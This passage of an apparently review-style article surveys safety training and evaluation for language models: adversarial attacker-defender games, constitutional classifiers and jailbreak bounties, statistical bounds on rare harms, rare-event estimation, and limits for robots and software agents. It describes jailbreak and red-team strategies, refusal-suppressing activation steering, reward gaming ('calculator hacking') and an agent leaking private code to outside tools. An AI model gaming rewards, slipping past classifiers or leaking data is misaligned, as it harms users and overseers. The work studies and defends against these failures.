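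However, the safety guarantee comes entirely from this requirement, because a model that gives the best answer to every prompt is safe no matter who writes the prompts. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the defender's ideal policy in their version of the game doesn't depend on the attacker. The attacker matters in practice because a real network learns from a limited number of prompts and has to generalise to the rest. The theorems don't address how well it generalises. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. In both theorems, "safe" means only that the judge would call the answer safe.

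Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-14B with training on a fixed set of attacks. In one collection of adversarial prompts, 37.2% drew harmful answers after Self-RedTeam and 50.5% after training on the fixed set. On HarmBench's ready-made attacks, the figures were 6.4% and 8.4%, and a third benchmark showed no real difference. An automated attacker that could adapt over several turns still succeeded on 62–80% of requests against the three Qwen models trained with Self-RedTeam, compared with 76–88% before training.

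Paulus and colleagues use separate models for the attacker and defender, because a model that can write good attacks is itself unsafe. They also reject the zero-sum rule, under which the attacker wins whenever the defender loses, because the attacker can then win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker wins if the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so it has to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless requests look harmful.

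This method reduced the success rate of HarmBench's ready-made attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 31.6% to 4.7%. Two attackers that adapt to the model and write readable prompts succeeded 45–49% of the time before training and 7–10% afterwards. A third, which produces unreadable text, still succeeded 25% of the time after training. Paulus and colleagues trained the model only against readable prompts, so it was strongest against the kind of attack it was trained on.

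After the same training, a Llama model answered 69.9% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, down from 98.8%, although it answered slightly more of the harmless prompts in *XSTest*. Training the attacker made little difference on HarmBench, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time, compared with 5.1% when the attacker was kept fixed. But it made a larger difference on a broader collection of attacks, where the rates were 8.5% and 16.6%. Having the judge score answers one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs had a greater effect, raising attack success to 14.1% on HarmBench and 30.8% on the broader collection.

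### When the attacker runs out of ideas

Yu and colleagues describe two ways such games fail. In the first, the attacker settles on a few attacks that work, so the defender never faces the others. In the second, the attacker moves on to new attacks, and the defender loses its resistance to earlier ones.

*MAGIC* provides good evidence of the first problem. After 150 training steps, its attacker succeeded 44% of the time against four models it had not trained with. After 300 steps, its success rate was 14%, lower than the 33% of an attacker with no training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also reports that training both sides together tends to make attacks less varied, which may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar ones. Training against a fixed defender can reduce variety even more. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker trained this way used one tactic for 86% of its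 attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in Self-RedTeam, which trains both sides together.

DACE gives the attacker extra reward for covering neglected combinations of harm and style. It also stores attacks that once worked and keeps testing the defender on them. If a stored attack has succeeded $s$ times and failed $f$ times, DACE estimates its chance of working again as $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. An attack with one success and no failures starts at two thirds. Both counts shrink every round, so old results lose influence as the defender changes. Training favours attacks that seem likely to work and occasionally retests those with little evidence.

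The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B after each kind of training, and how many harmless prompts the model still answered:

| Training | Plain harmful requests | Strongest single-turn attacker tested | At least one success in ten multi-turn attempts | Harmless *XSTest* prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 25.6% | 75.0% | 94.9% | 94.0% |
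| Self-RedTeam | 19.4% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| MAGIC | 13.4% | 54.7% | 85.4% | 94.5% |
| DACE | 12.2% | 42.8% | 79.1% | 94.0% |

DACE made the model more robust in every test without making it refuse more of these harmless prompts. But the model's failure rate was still 12%, 43% or 79%, depending on who wrote the prompts and how many attempts they had. Its failure rate was zero on one benchmark of ready-made attacks, so a developer who had seen only that result would have thought the problem was solved.

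These are small open models, and a larger one might generalise better. But the games improve on Safe RLHF's red-team rounds mainly by updating the prompts more often, and the defender still trains on whatever prompts the attacker finds.

### Classifiers around the model

A developer can also screen the model's inputs and outputs. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described doing this with live traffic.

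Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's version. They write rules for what the model may and may not discuss about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, have a language model generate examples of both, and train classifiers on the examples. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway.

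In tests with 10,000 synthetic attacks, the model alone refused 14%. With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95%, but it also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computing power. Sharma and colleagues also offered up to $15,000 to people who could find a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, though the prototype they attacked refused far more harmless requests than the later version.

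Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, improved the system by having one classifier read the prompt and answer together. To save computing power, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final version, the cheap screen reads the model's internal activations. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Red teams found the following:

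| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cheap screen, then a better classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The trend is encouraging, but the last figure is based on a single vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, after considerable effort. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final version when Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* announced that version.

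The improvement in false alarms is much clearer. Over a month of real use, the final version refused 0.05% of harmless queries. For 100 million harmless queries, that is 50,000 mistaken refusals, compared with 380,000 at the earlier rate. The final version adds only about 1% to computing costs.

An average works well for false alarms. People with harmless questions don't search for wordings that will set off the classifier, so last month's rate is a good guide to next month's. The past success rate of attacks is not a reliable guide, because attackers change their methods once a defence starts to work. Cunningham and colleagues say that no defence is perfectly robust.

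### Can training leave attackers to other safeguards?

If classifiers can stop most attacks, training may only have to make harm rare in ordinary use, and an expected-cost limit could be good enough. Dai and colleagues themselves recommend adding checks before and after the model's response. Sharma and colleagues compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which have holes in different places.

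Lowering the model's own failure rate can help even against attackers. According to Anthropic, the first classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, so they let through about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If better training reduced the model's own failure rate from 86% to 10%, and the classifiers still missed one in twenty, only about 0.5% of attacks would succeed.

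But this calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, and an attacker searches for prompts on which they all fail. An attacker can also keep trying. With a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts would give a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The outer layers can help against persistent attackers by identifying them. If the developer suspended an account after ten attempts, the attacker's chance of success before suspension would be about 5%. Attackers can open new accounts, but that takes time and makes a large search harder. An expected-cost limit is therefore easiest to defend when the developer runs the model on its own servers, can watch for repeated attempts, and has good classifiers for the worst harms.

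Anthropic's published results concern weapons of mass destruction, where the developer can list forbidden topics fairly precisely. Safe RLHF's categories also include financial crime, hate speech and self-harm. A request for help with a persuasive letter could come from a fraudster or a charity, and a classifier that sees only the text may not be able to distinguish them. Developers have to rely more on training to prevent such harms.

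The argument fails for models that anyone can download, because users can run them without the classifiers and undo the safety training. Paulus and colleagues tested a public version of Llama 3.1 8B after somebody had removed its safety training. HarmBench's attacks succeeded 64.5% of the time against this version, compared with 25.0% against the original.

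## Checking a limit when harms are rare

A developer can check any limit on only a finite number of responses. A few thousand are usually enough to estimate an average score, but it takes millions to show directly that a harm occurs less than once in a million responses. Several groups have therefore looked for methods that need fewer.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model responds harmfully at a rate $p$, and the developer checks $n$ independent responses. The chance that none of them is harmful is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time satisfies

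$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a developer who finds no harmful responses in a sample of $n$ can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful responses is below about $3/n$. So 3,000 harmless responses support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, and a claim that it is below one in a million requires about three million. If one response in the sample is harmful, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

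Measuring a rate takes even more samples than bounding it. The relative error of a plain estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so a 10% error requires $n = 100/p$, or about ten million samples for a rate of one in 100,000. *SCARCE* (2026), which adapts a rare-event method from structural engineering to language models, gives the same figure.

Most of the safety results in this field come from much smaller tests. SafeDPO gave no unsafe responses to *XSTest*'s 200 harmful prompts, but a model that failed on 1.5% of such prompts would have had a 5% chance of doing equally well. The samples also have to be independent. A test with a hundred responses to each of 30 prompts has 3,000 responses, but if the model always fails on 1% of prompts, the 30 will include none of those prompts 74% of the time.

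An average is much easier to check, because its standard error depends only on the spread of the scores and the number of samples. If 3,000 responses have an average cost of −4 and a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is 0.15, so the developer can be confident that the true average is below Safe RLHF's stricter threshold of −3. The CVaR at the 0.1% level would depend on only the worst three of those responses. A per-response limit is even harder to check, because a single harmful response violates it and no number of clean responses can prove that it holds. After $n$ clean responses, the true rate of harmful ones could still be $3/n$.

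This is a real advantage of averages, especially during training, when a small batch of responses contains almost no information about one-in-a-million failures.

However, the average is easy to check partly because rare harms hardly affect it. If harmful responses score 5 and all others score −10, raising the harmful share from zero to 1% raises the average by only 0.15, the same as the standard error above. An average of true damage would be much harder to check. Suppose one response in 10,000 does 100 units of harm and the rest do none. A test of 3,000 responses would include no harmful responses 74% of the time, and the developer would record an average of zero.

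### A safety test on new prompts

A model that meets an average limit during training may still break it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a formal test. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF, has four steps:

1. They divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. They train a candidate model on the training set under a deliberately pessimistic limit. The average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation has to be within the threshold $d$. A model selected for low cost on certain prompts tends to look safer on them than it really is, and the extra margin makes it more likely to pass the later test.
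3. The candidate answers the $m$ test prompts. From the average cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, they calculate an upper confidence bound,
$$U = \bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$
where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of error.
4. If $U \le d$, they accept the model. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

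They prove that if a model's true average exceeds the limit, this procedure accepts it with probability at most $\delta$. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for a large test unless a few extreme scores dominate. It also assumes that users will send the same mixture of prompts as the test contains. The guarantee covers a single test, so it would not hold if a developer kept retraining until some model passed on the same test set.

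In 30 trials with a small Qwen model and $\delta = 0.1$, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. By the rule of three, that puts the failure rate below about 10%, just enough to support the claim. Chittepu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under five thresholds from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF met all but −9 and −12. The new method met all five, but with only one run at each threshold.

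On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 rated the new method's answer more helpful 55% of the time and Safe RLHF's more helpful 30% of the time, and it rated them more harmless 46% and 29% of the time, respectively. The pessimistic limit probably explains some of the improvement in harmlessness, but Safe RLHF might have achieved a similar improvement with a lower threshold.

The guarantee applies only to the average, so it doesn't prevent safety compensation, in which very safe responses offset harmful ones. If 65% of 4,000 test responses were harmful and scored 5, and the rest scored −10, the upper bound on the average with $\delta = 0.1$ would be about −0.1, and the model would pass a limit of zero.

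The cost model's zero point is also doubtful, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the model on comparisons alone, without the "safe" and "unsafe" labels used in Safe RLHF. An arbitrary shift in the scores could therefore turn a pass into a failure.

A developer could bound the frequency of harm by applying the same procedure to a cost of 1 for each harmful response and 0 for any other, but they would need a different formula for the bound. If all 4,000 responses were harmless, the standard deviation would be zero, so the t-test would give an upper bound of zero. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.075%.

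### A confidence bound on the tail

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, bound the CVaR instead of the average. They leave the language model unchanged and choose a cutoff for an automatic harm score so that the responses below it have an acceptable CVaR according to human ratings.

To find the cutoff, they generate several responses to each of a few thousand prompts and collect automatic scores and human ratings for them. For each possible cutoff, they discard the responses that score above it and record the worst human rating among those left for each prompt. They then calculate the CVaR of these ratings across prompts, add a margin for sampling error, and choose the most permissive cutoff that meets the target with 95% confidence. In use, the system generates new responses until one scores below the cutoff, or declines to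 answer.

The guarantee holds even if the automatic score predicts human judgement poorly. An inaccurate score forces a stricter cutoff, so the system has to draw more responses before it finds an acceptable one. This improves on trusting the cost model because human ratings determine whether the system meets the limit.

A test on toxic language used 10,000 prompts, with 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B. The method kept the CVaR within the target on held-out prompts. The "human" ratings came from a toxicity classifier, and the automatic scores from a deliberately biased version of it, so the experiment shows that the statistics work but not how well the method works with real people's ratings.

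The tails were also large, covering the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of outcomes. With 6,000 prompts for choosing the cutoff, the worst 10% contains 600 prompts, but the worst 0.1% contains only six, too few for the main guarantee, which is accurate only for large samples. Chen and colleagues also tried an older bound that is valid for any sample size. With 6,000 prompts, that bound has to treat the worst 1.8% of outcomes as being as bad as the scale allows, so it gives the developer no information about harms rarer than that.

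### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples by making the harm artificially common. The developer samples from an altered model $q$ that misbehaves more often than the real model $p$, and gives each harmful response a weight to correct for the alteration:

$$\Pr_p(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is harmful}\}\right].$$

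Suppose the real model gives harmful responses once in a million times, and the alteration makes each of them 100,000 times as likely. About 100 of 1,000 samples from the altered model will then be harmful. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a response, so the estimate is 0.001/1,000, or one in a million. However, the altered model may hardly ever produce some kinds of harm that the real model does. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the error can't be detected from the samples.

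*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) benchmarks such methods. The task is to estimate how often a very small language model, given random strings of tokens, will have a particular token as its top prediction. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

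Importance sampling over the inputs did best. A second approach splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so that $n$ inputs yield $n^2$ artificial ones. It was less accurate but still better than plain sampling, and it has the advantage of working without finding any input that triggers the output. Real harms are much harder to define than a single token, and real prompts are not random strings.

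On the same benchmark, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because it never found an input that produced them. The recombination method tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as six successive one-in-ten steps give a one-in-a-million chance. Its estimates centred closer to the true values but varied more from token to token. It usually scored better when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, while the recombination method scored better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. Somebody checking for catastrophic harm should probably prefer the heavier penalty on underestimates, and treat an estimate of zero as a failed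 search.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied harmful answers rather than single tokens. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response. The same change raised the share for Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 18%.

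To need fewer responses, they create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse, and then apply importance sampling. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than the plain method, and 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but outside auditors often don't.

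In the same experiments, Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways, without intending any of them as an attack. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. Because the estimate can be negligible for one prompt and large for a close paraphrase, testers need to try many prompts and not only sample many responses to each one.

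Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent method in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. It retrains a copy of the model to make the rare event more likely, while keeping the copy close enough to the original for the weights to stay stable. The method needs no examples of the event to start. Using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, they tested it on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with retraining included.

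Once the researchers had trained a copy of GPT-2, 128 samples gave an estimate that was usually within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That error is too large for most purposes, but the estimate can still distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a million. The researchers chose events they could verify independently, such as whether certain tokens appear, so the method's accuracy on harmful advice is still unknown.

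### Forecasting from a small test

Even a perfect estimate for each test prompt leaves open what will happen on the millions of prompts that nobody tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst prompts in a small test to the worst in a large deployment. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful response. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. They find that, for large $n$, it roughly follows

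$$-\log Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-k},$$

and they estimate $A$ and $k$ from the ten worst prompts in the test. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in prompts. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of $10^{-2}$, and the worst of 100,000 a probability of 10%. A model can therefore look perfectly safe in a test of 1,000 prompts and still fail regularly on some prompt after release.

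They tried this on several versions of Claude, using automatically generated requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

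Most of these forecasts were of the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the forecasts were right three times out of four about whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time.

These are useful results for a method that needs so little data, but the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, so the forecasts don't cover attackers who change their approach.

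OpenAI has tried to forecast how often a model will misbehave in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take past ChatGPT conversations, remove the last response, have a new model write a replacement, and use another model to grade it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they grade real conversations the same way and compare the rates. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

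The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates. Where a rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time for disallowed content, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, especially in the software tools the model could use, rather than to changes in what people asked.

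This kind of forecast suits an average limit well because it uses ordinary prompts in their ordinary proportions. It is less informative about very rare harms. Before the GPT-5.4 study, the researchers set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic.

### Small rates and a billion users

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each received one response a week, a harmful rate of one in a million would mean 1,200 harmful responses a week. The 0.003% detection threshold would mean 36,000, and the 0.1% that 3,000 clean samples can support would mean 1.2 million. Users receive more than one response a week, so the true numbers would be higher.

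To show with 95% confidence that a model would give fewer than one harmful response a week at this scale, a developer would need 3.6 billion samples without a harmful response, equal to three weeks of the same traffic.

The result of this calculation depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies measured failure rates by the expected number of queries in the same way, using 9,000 responses per model. Under its broader definitions, which include failures to refuse and gibberish, the totals changed, and so did the ratios between the models' failure rates.

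The most detailed company figures concern people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear for 0.07% of users and in 0.01% of messages. If these shares still hold, 1.2 billion weekly users would include about 1.8 million people showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 840,000 showing possible signs of psychosis or mania.

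It is harder to find out how many of them get a bad answer. An updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, according to automatic graders, up from 77% for the previous version. The figure rose from 27% to 92% for conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and from 50% to 97% for those about emotional reliance.

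OpenAI selected these conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the remaining 9% shouldn't be applied to 1.8 million people. For real traffic, the company reports that undesired responses fell by 65–80%, but it doesn't report the starting rate. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, so outsiders can't calculate how many people are affected.

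### The judge's own errors

Every method in this section needs something to decide which responses are harmful. Suppose a judge catches a share $s$ of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones. If the true rate is $p$, the measured rate will approach

$$s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

As $p$ approaches zero, the measured rate approaches $f$. A judge with a false alarm rate of 0.1% will flag about 0.1% of responses, whether the model does harm once in a million responses or never. More samples make the estimate more precise but don't remove this error. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

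False alarms affect the results on repeated sampling too. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless responses to a single request 63% of the time. The judge that Angell and colleagues used must have a lower false-alarm rate than that on Olmo's responses, since it flagged responses to only 18% of the requests, but some of those may still be false alarms.

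People can correct false alarms by reading the flagged responses. In a test of three million responses, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means reading about 3,000, which is manageable. Missed harms are a much bigger problem, because finding them means searching the other 2,997,000. They can also make a forecast appear accurate. Williams and colleagues use the same graders before and after release, so a harm that the graders don't recognise would be missing from both the prediction and the check.

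Human raters can also disagree about a response. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate responses about mental health, they agreed only 71–77% of the time. When experts disagree this often about a type of response, a claim of one failure in a million has no clear meaning. Such a claim makes more sense for harms that nearly everyone would recognise, such as working instructions for a nerve agent.

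## Conversations, software agents and robots run by language models

Dai and colleagues trained Safe RLHF only on single exchanges, and they list multi-turn conversation as a possible extension. The robotic version of the limit makes more sense once a system acts over many steps, because costs add up within an episode, each action changes what can happen next, and the system can sometimes correct a mistake before the episode ends. But a limit on average cost is poorly suited to actions that can't be undone.

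### Limits over a whole conversation

A model that rarely fails in any one response can still be likely to fail at least once in a long conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) calculates that if a model has a guaranteed 95% chance of staying safe in each turn, its guaranteed chance of staying safe throughout is 60% over ten turns, 36% over 20 and 8% over 50. These are minimums against an attacker who adapts after every answer, so the true chances could be higher.

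Conversations can also go wrong without an attacker. In *LCO* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement, and toxicity grew in 50–80% of the runs. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are old now, but the problem is general because each rewrite starts from the previous one and small changes accumulate.

A cost model that scores one response at a time may miss harm spread over several responses. A user could collect a dangerous procedure in five parts, each harmless by itself. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) therefore includes the dialogue history in the state and sets a threshold on cumulative discounted cost for each kind of harm. Discounting is an odd choice here because, with a discount factor of 0.95, dangerous instructions in the fiftieth turn would count only 8% as much as the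 same instructions in the first.

Other multi-turn methods don't enforce a limit. *MTSA* (2025) treats toxicity as cumulative and trains each response on the rewards that come later in the conversation. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) starts from a constrained problem but turns it into a combined reward that gives extra weight to turns where the model is sometimes safe and sometimes not.

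The clearest test of an average limit in dialogue concerns money. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents for the delivery company Meituan to settle complaints about late, damaged or missing food. The agents could offer vouchers at an average rate of no more than 30%. A larger language model played the customers and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

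The trained 14-billion-parameter agent gave vouchers at a rate of 27.5% with difficult customers and 28.7% with easier ones. The 7-billion-parameter agent slightly exceeded the limit, at 30.8% and 34.6%. GPT-4.1, which only had instructions to follow, gave them about 70% of the time. Gao and colleagues also adjusted the multiplier based on the accumulated excess and how fast the excess was changing. With a simpler update, the smaller agent's rate with difficult customers was 34.5% instead of 30.8%.

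A limit on average cost works well for vouchers because they each cost about the same, the company pays for all of them, and a generous settlement in one conversation can offset a smaller one in another.

### SafeVLA

Several of Safe RLHF's developers returned to robots in *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a vision-language-action model. This kind of model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "find a bed", and outputs movements. The researchers started with SPOC, a model trained to imitate expert demonstrations, and trained it further in simulated homes under an expected-cost limit.

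In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues begin by requiring every episode to have zero cost. They then say that solving this directly with reinforcement learning is not feasible, and limit the average cost instead, as Dai and colleagues had done for text.

They also changed how they define cost. The first version charges 1 for a collision that could damage the robot, 1 for moving an unrelated object, and 2 for moving several at once. The final version charges 1 for each violation in five categories:

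- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting something the robot saw earlier but can no longer see
- damaging fragile objects near the target
- knocking down something in a precarious position, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

The main results are the same in both versions, so the simulator probably counted the same events under new names.

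The main baseline, FLaRe, trains the same starting model for task success alone. A variant subtracts the safety cost from the reward. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost and report the following success rates and average costs per episode:

| Task | SafeVLA | FLaRe | FLaRe with cost subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 |
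| Pick up an object | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 |
| Find and pick up an object | 63.7%, cost 8.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |

The main reported result is an 83.58% fall in cost compared with FLaRe, which matches the fall in the sum of the three averages. The robot also completed slightly more tasks, so it didn't become safer by abandoning them.

The cost depended heavily on the training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model on simple one-room scenes without the deliberate hazards, the cost of finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9. Making the test scenes unfamiliar by changing their colours raised the cost of the hardest task to 15.3, well over its limit of about 8.7.

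Zhang and colleagues also report encouraging results beyond the overall average cost. The highest cost they plot for a single SafeVLA episode is 10, compared with 358 for FLaRe. On tasks designed to be practically impossible, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2, against 71.7 for FLaRe and 14.6 for the original SPOC model, so it usually failed safely.

Their claim to have eliminated episodes with costs above 10 is too strong, however. The average cost on the hardest task was 8.1 under normal conditions but 15.3 with new colours, so some episodes with new colours must have cost more than 10. The reported correlations between cost and success imply a sample of about 190 episodes. If the plot uses the same sample, seeing no episodes above 10 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 1.6%, by the rule of three.

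SafeVLA cut the total cost from FLaRe's 12.0 to 1.8, but it had more violations involving dangerous equipment, 0.065 per episode compared with 0.020. The numbers are small enough that this increase could be chance, but the limit would not have prevented it, because all five categories share one budget and bumping into a wall counts the same as touching a stove. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real robots would need costs weighted by severity, which depends on the setting. Broken glassware, for example, is worse in a laboratory than at home.

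Later work on robots differs on whether to keep the average limit. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps it but predicts future safety costs with a model that generates video of what the robot's actions would lead to. *ShieldVLA* (2026) instead estimates which states are still safe. The robot pursues its task within this safe region and focuses on recovery near its edge. Across five benchmarks, this reduced safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. *VLSA* (2025) leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a layer that enforces physical constraints while the robot is running.

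In *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) count a household robot's plan as safe only if every action and the final state are safe, instead of using an average. The final-state condition rules out a plan in which the robot cooks dinner correctly but leaves the stove on. Their training improved safety by 8.55–15.22% compared with agents based on GPT-4.

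### Software agents

Work on agents that use software tools has mostly kept the limit on expected cost. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives each limit its own multiplier, so minor errors can't use up the allowance for serious ones. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies this method to clinical agents, with a limit on how often they fail to escalate cases that need it. A separate limit applies at each step, where the agent can choose only actions that the environment permits in the current state. The multiplier for missed escalations is capped at 6 to keep training stable. The paper states that this gives no hard guarantee and reports the measured safety levels instead.

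Many of the "costs" in this literature are not harms. *CAPO* (2026) limits an agent's average rates of unnecessary tool use and of requests for human help. Limiting requests for help could make an agent more dangerous, since asking is often the safest thing to do when it is unsure. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets a hard limit on the tool fees for each task. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2026) minimises spending subject to a reliability constraint, and spending fell by up to 30% on two question-answering benchmarks.

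*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes comparing attempts at a task on usefulness only if they break no safety rule. In its example, several attempts fix the same login bug, and one produces a better-looking patch by sending the company's private code to an outside tool. The proposed rule disqualifies that attempt. This is stricter than a limit on average harm, under which the attempt could still be chosen if the average stayed within the limit.

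### One error per 100 tasks

Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 customer requests a month and is allowed an average of one minor error per 100 requests. If each error is assigned a cost of 1, the limit is an expected cost of 0.01 per request.

This rule works well for formatting slips, such as a date in the wrong order. The company can expect about 100 a month, which is about eight hours of work if each takes five minutes to fix. If the slips are independent, the monthly count will usually be between 80 and 120, so the company will soon notice if the agent gets worse.

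If the agent can also delete a customer's database, and a deletion counts as one error, the budget permits 100 deletions a month. Counting each deletion as 10,000 errors would lower the limit to one per million tasks, or about one every eight years. But by the rule of three, the company would need three million tasks without a deletion, or 25 years of use, to confirm that the agent meets this limit.

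Training would also go badly, because most batches of 1,000 tasks would contain no deletions and the multiplier would respond only to formatting slips. A single deletion would raise a batch's average cost to at least 10, a thousand times the limit, and the multiplier would increase sharply.

It makes more sense to set separate limits according to whether somebody can undo the damage:

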